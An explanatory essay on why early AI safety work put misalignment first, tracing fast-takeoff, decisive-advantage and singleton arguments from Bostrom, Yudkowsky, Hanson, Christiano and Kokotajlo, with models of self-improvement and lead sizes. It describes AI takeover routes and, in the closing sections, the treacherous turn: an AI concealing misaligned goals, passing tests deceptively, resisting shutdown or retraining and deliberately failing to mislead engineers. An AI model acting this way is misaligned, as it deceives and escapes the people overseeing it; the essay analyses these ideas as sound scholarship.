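# Fast takeoff, decisive advantage and why AI safety put misalignment first

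## What is being explained, and the terms it needs

Research on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this fear from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines dominating people, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) systematically presented ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had first developed on blogs, and became the standard statement of the problem.

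In the mid-2010s, writers on AI safety focused mostly on one catastrophe, in which a single, extremely capable AI system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have and takes control of the world. They wrote much less about wars between states, races between companies, AI-backed dictatorship or a slow loss of human influence. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risk had so far dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about alignment, likewise thinks much of the classic literature concentrates on a superintelligent system able to overpower the rest of civilisation.

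None of these writers counted papers. They were describing a literature they knew well, and Critch, Russell and Kasirzadeh were also arguing for a broader view of risk, which gave them some reason to describe the older one as narrow. Carlsmith had less reason to do so, since misalignment is his own subject. Wei Dai, who took part in the early online discussions, gave a different account in reply to a 2019 post on the subject. He wrote that many other arguments had come up early, but that people had later failed to write them up clearly or emphasise them as much. So the fact to explain is that other dangers were known but few people worked on them.

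One explanation for why AI safety put misalignment first is that early authors expected AI to improve so quickly, once it reached roughly human level, that one system would gain a lead nobody could reverse. That system's goals would then determine everything that came afterwards, so getting them right mattered more than any other problem. On this account, authors began to take dangers from competition, concentrated power and the structure of society more seriously when they came to expect smoother progress, with many capable systems at once.

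Much of this account comes from *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), written at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Adamczewski credited many of the ideas to his colleague Ben Garfinkel. Adamczewski reads *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on alignment with the assumption of a sudden jump in capabilities, and as needing that jump to conclude that catastrophe is likely. For this reading of the book to explain why people worked on misalignment, they must have done so because they accepted the book's argument, and Adamczewski remarked that it is not always clear which arguments motivate people in the field.

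The political scientist Allan Dafoe guessed at a different motive. In *AI Governance* (2020), he wrote that people concerned above all with existential risk often favour the "superintelligence perspective", probably because it offers the most novel, concrete and direct ways for humans to lose all power. If he is right, they favoured it partly because the scenario was vivid, and they could have changed their minds about the speed of progress without changing their priorities.

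### How long, how sudden, how many winners

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects several definitions of the term. Barnett compiled them after pressing people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and noticing that they often meant quite different things.

Bostrom used a clock. He measured the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect, and called the takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, looked at the economy instead. Write $W(t)$ for world output at time $t$ (in years), and let $s$ be the start of the first one-year interval in which output doubles. Christiano's takeoff is slow if a complete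 four-year doubling comes first, that is, if there is some $t$ with

$$t + 4 \le s \quad\text{and}\quad W(t+4) \ge 2\,W(t).$$

A takeoff is fast if the economy starts doubling in one year without first having doubled over four years. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year ($2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$), and doubling in one year takes 100%. An economy that grew at 19% for four years and then doubled in the fifth would therefore have gone through a "slow" takeoff. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, according to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre. One person can use "slow" to mean a few years and another to mean a century.

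The most important definitions for this explanation describe the world when the powerful system arrives. A *fast takeoff* is so rapid that the decisive system arrives before weaker AI has transformed the world. That system faces institutions and rivals much like today's. In a *continuous takeoff*, slightly weaker systems come first and change the world greatly, so the strongest system arrives among near-equals. People who argue that takeoff will be continuous often call it "slow", though it may last only a few years.

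Barnett had earlier defined continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI arrives roughly when one would expect from extrapolating past progress. He also reported the problem that whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which past period one extrapolates from. For example, someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead over the runner-up large enough for one actor or system to achieve complete world domination. A system could outclass every human and still lack this advantage because other systems outclass every human too. An outcome is *unipolar* if it has one dominant power and *multipolar* if it has several competing ones. The philosopher Goldstein frames the question as whether one superintelligence shapes the future or several do, by cooperating or fighting.

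Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing up how long the takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps, and how many powers are left at the end. CeSIA points out that very rapid progress can follow a smooth, predictable curve, and that progress over many years can include an unforeseen breakthrough. The economist Robin Hanson's position shows why the number of powers needs to be considered separately. He argued that AI could bring the doubling time of the world economy down to months, but that no single project would outstrip the rest of the world. Most people would call that fast, yet Hanson's main opponent in the debate over "foom" was Yudkowsky, who used the word for a sudden, local explosion of one system's intelligence.

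Smooth progress can also end with a single winner. If more computing power reliably yields better systems, a company with a large enough lead in computing power can use its better systems to improve its training methods, attract investment and pull further ahead without any sudden jump. CeSIA thinks that a fast takeoff favours a unipolar outcome and that a slow one gives others time to catch up. This seems right as a tendency, but it leaves a good deal of room for exceptions, and the usual explanation moves from "sudden" to "single winner" as though they were one assumption.

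### The kinds of danger

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The term applies whether there is one such system or ten thousand, and however fast they are. The *misalignment-first priority* is the view that preventing misalignment deserves more effort than addressing any other AI risk. Someone can hold this view and still think AI-driven war would be terrible, because the view is about where the next researcher or dollar should go.

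*Structural risk* is harm that comes from the incentives and relations between actors, rather than from one system's fault or one person's malice. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea because analysts were sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, and both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Its example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one prominent interpretation, this helped bring on the First World War, although nobody misused a train and the trains ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest a test. If the level of risk would have been about the same had one engineer been more careful, or one malicious person less malicious, the cause is structural.

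The test does not sort cases cleanly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors while the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. That was an accident with a structural cause. One can reserve the term "structural risk" for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but a later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that its boundaries are then vague. That vagueness matters for any attempt to count how many authors worried about structural risk and when they began to.

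*Power concentration* is the danger that a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control. This can happen even if the AI does exactly what its owners ask. Dafoe sketches one route, in which AI weakens the bargaining position of labour, makes surveillance and repression cheap, and in the extreme allows a totalitarian government that nobody can dislodge. A unipolar outcome involves power concentration in this sense only if people, rather than a machine, hold the power. Several later authors worry instead about *gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

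### Four links

A *risk scenario*, also called a threat model, is a specified route from AI development to catastrophe. The explanation divides into four claims that can be tested separately.

1. *A fast takeoff makes one system's goals decisive.* This is a claim about how events would go. To test it one has to look for a route from speed to lasting control by one system, and ask whether the route needs anything besides speed.
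2. *If one system's goals will be decisive, misalignment comes first.* There is an obvious gap here. A system that wins a decisive advantage and obeys its makers hands the advantage to its makers, and then the urgent problem is who they are. The step needs some reason to think that misalignment is the likelier or the worse of the two.
3. *When takeoff views changed, risk scenarios changed.* This one is about history and about order. Scenarios with many actors should appear after the turn towards continuous takeoff, and mainly in the work of people who had made that turn.
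4. *The people who changed the scenarios were already insiders.* An *insider* is someone with public work on AI existential risk at least five years before the text in question, and a *new entrant* is someone without it. For a scenario published in 2019, an insider must have published on the subject by 2014. The line is crude: a researcher who started publishing in 2016 counts as a new entrant in 2019 and as an insider in 2021.

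These claims can fail independently. The first two could be sound reasoning even if the history happened differently, or insiders could have written every new scenario for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

Readers of Adamczewski's piece raised two difficulties with testing them. The first is that beliefs about takeoff come in degrees. One reader had the impression that many people moved by the sudden-jump arguments thought a jump was less than 50% likely, perhaps very unlikely, but prepared for it because the stakes were so high. Such a person could halve their probability of a jump without changing jobs, or change jobs after a fairly small revision. Asking people whether they "believe in" fast takeoff will miss these differences in degree.

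The other difficulty is that particular worries do not always match particular takeoff speeds. A reader pointed out that some of the oldest concerns on the forum LessWrong, such as whether a system that rewrites itself will keep its values, have nothing to do with sudden growth. The same reader noted that arms races, supposedly a concern of the newer writing, make most sense if the racers expect sudden growth to reward whoever moves first. Dafoe, too, places races inside the superintelligence perspective, because developers who think the winner takes all have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. A text about competition is therefore weak evidence that its author has stopped expecting a fast takeoff, and one has to check what the competition is supposed to lead to.

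### The rival account

The main alternative explanation is that the field's average opinion changed because new people joined with new concerns, while existing members mostly kept their beliefs.

Ngo (2019) wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* after a conference where he was struck by how varied people's reasons for working on AI safety were. The post lists at least six distinct arguments. Ngo found this slightly worrying, because a field that keeps its conclusion while changing its reasons may be rationalising. Dai's defence of the early authors was a reply to this. In the discussion below the post, Ngo offered three possible reasons for the shift in arguments, which could all be true. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and formulated their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds.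 Or the proponents might have held much the same views throughout and changed only their emphasis. Ngo, who called himself a newcomer with a limited perspective, said he would be rather surprised if any one of these explained most of the change.

The explanation from takeoff speed needs the second of Ngo's possibilities, and the rival account is the first. A reader of Adamczewski's piece proposed a variant in which nobody changes their mind and the "new" concerns are old ones. The reader argued that surely some people in 2010 already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but that the field did not count them as members then and does now.

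If the explanation from takeoff speed is right, the new scenarios should come from people already known for earlier work in the field. Those people should have come to expect a continuous takeoff before or while they wrote about many-actor dangers. Among people in the field today, those who expect a faster takeoff should rank misalignment higher among their concerns, regardless of when they joined the field.

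If the rival account is right, the new scenarios should come mostly from people with no earlier record in the field, often from other disciplines such as political science or economics. Veterans, even those who changed their minds about takeoff speed, should rank risks much as they did before. Two people who expect the same takeoff should have noticeably different priorities if one entered the field later or from another discipline.

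The possibility that only emphasis changed is harder to tell apart from the other two, because the new scenarios would have familiar names in that case too. The evidence to check is the early writing. If Dai is right, texts by people who then expected a sudden takeoff should already include worries about many competing actors. Dai also said that he and others had wanted a single dominant power partly because they thought a competitive, multipolar world might lead unavoidably to bad outcomes. If so, some early authors feared competition first, and that fear was one of their reasons for concentrating on the goals of a single system.

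## How a rapid takeoff could put one system in control

The explanation begins with the claim that if AI improves fast enough, one system ends up in charge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued first that an AI near human level could improve explosively, and then that explosive growth would turn a modest head start into permanent dominance. Yudkowsky (2013) had covered much of the same ground a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

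### Why improvement might feed on itself

Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is *optimisation power*, the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom called the expression qualitative, because intelligence and design effort have no agreed units. It still helps separate how hard people or machines are trying from how hard the problem is.

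The effort to improve an AI comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the AI itself. At first people supply nearly all of it, and Bostrom expected them to supply more as a promising project attracted staff and money. Eventually the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom called the *crossover*. From then on, each gain in the AI's ability also increases the effort going into improving it.

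Take the simple case in which the AI does all the work, so that $O = I$. If recalcitrance stays at a constant $R_0$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{R_0}, \qquad I(t) = I_0\,e^{t/R_0},$$

which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Now suppose that each improvement makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles. Then $R = R_0 I_0 / I$ and

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I^2}{R_0 I_0}, \qquad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - t/R_0}.$$

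This curve goes to infinity at $t = R_0$. If $R_0$ is twelve months, the system with constant recalcitrance doubles about every eight months and is 2.7 times as capable after a year. The system with falling recalcitrance doubles in six months, again in the next three, and again in the next six weeks, and it passes every finite level within the year. A real system would run into physical limits first, as Bostrom noted. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, the extra effort and difficulty cancel, and the system improves linearly.

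In Bostrom's example, people and the AI both work on improving the system. People alone would double its ability every 18 months, and the system becomes easier to improve as its ability grows. Once the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and it becomes a thousand times as capable within 18 months.

The conclusion depends on how the difficulty of improving AI changes around human level, and Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low there. There might already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of the new software, which he called a hardware overhang. A system that had just learned to read properly might absorb the Library of Congress in weeks. One missing insight might hold back a whole approach, so that the system leaps far past human level when somebody finds it. He also quoted Yudkowsky's point that the distance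 from a village idiot to Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on a scale that starts with mice, so an AI might cross it in about a month.

A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, part of an online reading group on the book, found this case weak. The participant argued that the overhangs were one-off gains that developers had probably already used up, so the case depended on a huge rise in effort. The objection has held up well for written knowledge, because developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start, so less unread text remains for the first system that can read. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

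Yudkowsky framed the issue as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its abilities to get more computing power or better algorithms, which increase its abilities, and then repeat the process. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads, through fission, to an average of $k$ new neutrons. The reaction grows if $k$ is above one and dies out if it is below one. Fermi's pile had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If $k$ had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

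If returns on thinking are poor, the result is a "fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish little more than one. If returns are just good enough to compound, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. If returns are very high, the first system to reach them rewrites its software, buys or steals computing power, works out how to design proteins, orders them from laboratories by email and uses them to build nanotechnology.

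Yudkowsky expected an AI to get very high returns from improving its own intelligence, partly because of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to make. Humans have also earned compound returns on farming, science and computers without being able to reinvest them in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky called his short version of the evolutionary argument incredibly oversimplified, and he presented the question as an open problem for others to formalise. The evidence is thin support for his conclusion because it covers only progress up to human level, while the dispute is about what happens beyond it.

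### What a six-month lead is worth

Fast growth by one system does not yet give it control, because rivals may be growing just as fast. Suppose that two projects follow exactly the same exponential curve and one started earlier. If ability doubles every $T$ and the lead is $L$, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}.$$

With a six-month lead, this factor is 1.09 if ability doubles every four years and about 67 million if it doubles every week. The other columns below give the factor for shorter leads.

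| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-month lead | One-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.003 |
| One year | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| One month | 64 | 2 | 1.17 |
| One week | 67 million | 20 | 2 |

If a rival can reproduce everything the leader does after a month, by reading its papers, hiring its staff or stealing its code, the lead is one month, however long it was originally. With monthly doubling, cutting a six-month lead to one month reduces the leader's advantage from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. With weekly doubling, a one-month lead is still a factor of 20, and rivals would have to copy everything within a week to reduce it to 2. The faster progress is, the faster rivals must copy the leader to keep its advantage small.

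Bostrom doubted that followers would keep up by copying the leader. He compared a leader to a racing cyclist, who shelters the riders close behind from the wind but not those who have dropped far back. Likewise, a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees to bribe.

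To estimate the likely size of a lead, he looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the intercontinental missile. The gaps ranged from one to 60 months. If a takeoff lasts hours or days, a gap like that means the first project finishes before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together, and a takeoff of months or years could go either way. Six races are a small sample. Both sides were also spending heavily and watching each other, which probably kept the gaps shorter than they might be in a field that governments had overlooked.

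The table also assumes steady exponential growth, which keeps the factor between leader and rival constant. When growth accelerates, the same lead in time produces a widening gap in capability. On Bostrom's curve, the one that doubles in 7.5 months after the crossover, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, the rival is still below four times the crossover level, and the factor is about 260. Bostrom's own example is a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover.

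The smaller a project is, the more its productivity must grow to give it a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output. Another participant objected that it would be enough for the team to overpower the world's armies or steal wealth faster than the economy created it. Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing theirs.

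A 64-fold increase would bring a laboratory with 0.01% of the world's resources to the equivalent of less than 1%, but it would give a state that already has a tenth of them an overwhelming advantage. With a 67-million-fold increase, starting size hardly matters, and the early argument was about increases on that scale.

### Why a decisive lead would last

Powerful actors usually face pressure from others. Leaner rivals overtake a company or state that spends on things other than winning, but if no rival can catch up, the leader can spend as it likes. In bargaining, the weaker side has a say as long as it can offer or withhold something. Bostrom imagined a lead so great that one nation could disarm all others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and hardly any damage. That nation would not need to make concessions. Selection can change a population without anyone intending it, as long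 as some variants multiply faster than others. But a sufficiently dominant AI could decide which variants exist, because it could, in Yudkowsky's words, "shut down, sandbox, or restrict the growth of any competitors".

Bostrom called the result a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. With outside pressures gone, the future depends on the singleton's goals.

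An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, though the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. Bostrom argued that much of what restrains people might not restrain an AI. People and states gain less from each additional unit of wealth or territory, so they rarely gamble everything for more. They follow moral rules and social roles, and they fear the confusion after a revolution. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent has no such factions, and it may have goals for which more resources are always better.

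Bostrom argues that the winner's goals would persist because an agent judges a proposed change of goals by the goals it has now. If it expects that a later version of itself with different goals would abandon the present ones, it has a reason to prevent the change. Human regimes change over time because rulers die and successors disagree, but software can copy itself exactly, and a singleton has no outside rival to force a change on it.

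This reasoning depends on the assumption that the winner would be a single agent. Yudkowsky's description of a widely distributed takeoff raises the possibility that a large machine intelligence would have to split into parts with their own local goals, because the parts could not communicate fast enough to act as a whole. Such a winner would have internal politics, and its goals could drift much as a government's do.

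Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if takeoff is sudden, researchers must work out how to align an AI beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first system controls the process. If takeoff is gradual, there is time to test weaker systems, but the outcome depends on the usual political and economic competition, which nobody controls.

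### Hanson's objection

Hanson expected fast growth without a single winner because he doubted that one project could keep its gains to itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can emerge and take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers would be unusually good at helping people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed working hypertext, and in a famous 1968 demonstration it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and email. He had about as good a head start as anyone could hope for, yet he lost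 most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson listed conditions that help the winner of a technology race pull far ahead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close, such as leaks and shared standards. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

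Hanson had given the underlying reason in an earlier mailing-list message, *Two draft papers*. A person can share ideas within their own head far more easily than with other people, but most innovation still comes from ideas that people share, because any one person is such a small part of the economy. An AI that communicated with itself somewhat more easily than with outsiders would be in the same position. It would need an enormous advantage in internal sharing to pull away from everyone else.

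Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his team work, but the researchers using them had the same brains as before. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

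In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky addressed the strongest form of Hanson's question, which is why the leading country has not left all others behind if knowledge compounds. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at around 8% a year and Australia at around 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because none of their genetic improvements could cross into the chimpanzee population. So a lot depends on whether improvements spread between AI projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genetic improvements stay within a species.

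Competing AI projects would resemble species if their designs were too different for improvements to transfer, if they kept their results secret, and if the key step were a single algorithm that only one of them had. They would resemble countries if their designs were alike and selling an innovation earned more than hoarding it. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected returns so high that the other conditions would not matter. He imagined a trick that delivered superintelligence five seconds after somebody found it, so that a runner-up would have to find it in the same five seconds to keep up. He called this example too extreme to be plausible, and it assumes the high returns that are in dispute. He conceded that sharing among open-source chess programs had sped up progress, and that this, with Hanson's argument, had moved him some way towards taking a world of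 many AIs seriously.

AI design since then has looked more like Hanson's picture. The leading companies build large neural networks with similar, mostly published architectures, and staff carry ideas between them when they change jobs. Hanson's expectation that the first human-level machines would be emulations of scanned brains has held up less well. Even if he is right about sharing, people might not keep up. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could trade improvements with one another while human brains, unable to install them, fell behind like a country that bans foreign investment.

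### Can a slower takeoff end the same way?

A single winner may not require a fast takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) granted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

He argued from military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared, and Germany in 1939 would have crushed the armies of 1910. He admitted that he was no historian, but felt fairly confident. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth what a thirty-year lead was worth before. *Preparing for the Intelligence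 Explosion* (2025) describes a similar speedup, with a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century took four years, a lead of a little over one year would equal thirty years of ordinary progress.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a lead of that size without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and can use everything published plus its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard is then ahead of every other, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Leaks would erode the hoard, but he saw no reason for leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, since people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but its own atomic bomb still came four years after the American one. A leading project would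 not have to sell its discoveries early to survive, because investors had long tolerated AI companies that lost money. England tried to hoard the early technology of the Industrial Revolution and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. If rivals formed a coalition to share research, he would count the coalition as another project.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when every project keeps all its ideas private. Getting 90% of the leader's new ideas from public research instead is like having a strong wind push both cars equally. The leader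 gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He added that none of the post's many critics had spotted the mistake.

A leader that keeps only a small share of its new ideas private gains only a small lead. Suppose that a share $s$ of the leader's new ideas stays private, and that the rival gets all the others but makes no private discoveries. As the stock of ideas grows, the original gap stops mattering, and the leader's total approaches $1/(1-s)$ times the rival's. With a 10% private share, the leader ends up with about 11% more ideas, which is a lead of less than five days if the stock doubles every month.

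Whether 11% could be decisive is a separate question. A commenter on the review suggested that the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". His historical claim allows a crude check. According to Yudkowsky's report, productivity in rich countries grew 0.75% a year through much of the twentieth century, and thirty years of growth at that rate would raise it by about 25%. If a decisive lead was roughly that large, a private share of 10% would be too small and a share of 20% would be just enough. Productivity is a poor stand-in for military strength, so this is at best a rough guide.

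In Kokotajlo's revised view, whether one project could gain a decisive advantage depends mainly on how concentrated research is. He thought that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. To his surprise, Christiano agreed that a major state could pull ahead and easily win a war, and doubted only that something as small as a company could. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness, later went further, claiming that a country with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it. Kokotajlo answered the doubt about companies by imagining a different route, in which a company already captured by its own AIs takes over its government without a war, through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery". He still expected the spread of research across many projects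 to make a decisive advantage less likely, but thought one was probably more likely than in past periods of rapid growth.

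## The further premises that put misalignment first

If one system wins lasting control, its goals decide the future, but that leaves open what those goals will be. An AI that faithfully served an elected parliament would decide the future just as firmly as one that wanted something nobody had asked for. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), an argument map of the book, puts control and goals in separate premises. One is that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Another is the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a brilliant system could want almost anything. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) likewise lists the first system's decisive advantage as only one of three theses in Bostrom's argument that the default outcome might be doom.

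Orthogonality shows at most that bad goals are possible. To conclude that preventing misalignment deserves more effort than anything else, one has to add at least four claims:

1. Alignment is hard, so the winning system will probably have goals its makers did not intend.
2. Developers cannot learn to do it by trial and error, because a weak system may hide its aims until it is strong.
3. Any human likely to control the winner would be less bad than a misaligned system.
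4. Problems in the structure of society disappear after the takeoff, or do little lasting harm before it.

A fast takeoff is a good reason to doubt that trial and error will work and to expect structural problems to disappear, but it has almost no bearing on how hard alignment is or on what a human ruler would do with a decisive advantage.

### Would the winner's goals be wrong?

Bostrom's main reason to fear almost any goal was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all benefit from gathering resources and stopping anyone who might switch them off. The standard example is a factory owner who tells a superintelligent AI to maximise paperclip production. The AI works out that it can make the most paperclips by taking over the world's resources, and nobody can stop it. This deliberately silly scenario illustrates the worry that any goal simple enough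 to write down leaves out things people care about, and that a capable system would sacrifice whatever was left out.

Ben Garfinkel, whose ideas Adamczewski drew on, became interested in AI by reading *Superintelligence* and later became one of its closest critics. He gave a talk on the subject, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. He went into more detail two years later in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020).

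Garfinkel objected to the step from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the AI's goals will probably be dangerous". He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If an aeroplane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and only one has every window closed. Manufacturers still close every window because they don't choose a combination at random. To predict what an AI will want, one has to ask whether the process that produces it favours harmless goals.

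He also thought the factory owner's story had the order of events backwards. In the story, a finished mind arrives and then receives its goal. In machine learning, developers give a system feedback from the start, and it becomes more capable while the feedback shapes its behaviour. Developers can also train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so a machine might be able to learn human values even if they are hard to write down.

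These objections weaken the case that alignment is hard, but they don't show that it is easy. Feedback rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In the best-known example, which Garfinkel discussed, natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use birth control. People have other goals, such as food and sex, that accompanied reproduction in their ancestors' circumstances. An AI might similarly acquire goals that match the intended one in training but differ from it elsewhere. Garfinkel thought this problem might be temporary. A chimpanzee cannot even conceive of passing on its genes, but a more sophisticated system, trained for longer and in more varied situations, might settle on the goal its developers wanted. He had no firm view on how likely this was, and he expected people to notice such a problem well before it became catastrophic.

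### Why trial and error might fail

People usually learn to make a technology safe by watching it fail. Garfinkel mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of this point, that builders have strong incentives to keep bridges from falling down. On this view, AI companies would also fix their mistakes, even if alignment turned out to be difficult.

In Adamczewski's reconstruction of *Superintelligence*, the assumed sudden jump in capability produces a single winner, prevents anyone from solving alignment by experimenting on slightly weaker systems, and makes a deceptive system more likely to succeed. If he is right, a fast takeoff makes it more likely both that there is a single winner and that the winner is misaligned.

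Bostrom called the deception a *treacherous turn*. Suppose an AI has goals its makers would not like, and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they knew. It does best by cooperating until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, and then acting on its real goals. Until then, its makers will have seen only good behaviour, and probably more of it as the system became smarter.

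The trouble is that good behaviour is then poor evidence of good goals. By Bayes' rule, each time a system passes a test, the odds that it is misaligned change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

If an aligned system always passes a test and a misaligned one passes each test one time in ten, then passing three independent tests cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of a thousand. But passing even a thousand tests doesn't change the odds if the misaligned system can predict what the testers are looking for and always passes.

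Bostrom also described stranger versions. An AI might not mind being switched off if it expected its makers to give its successor similar goals. It could even fail on purpose in a way that led the engineers who examined it to trust the next system too much. A treacherous turn does not require a plan, either. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy would at first have to do good work, since it had no other means. Later it might discover that it could make him happier by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

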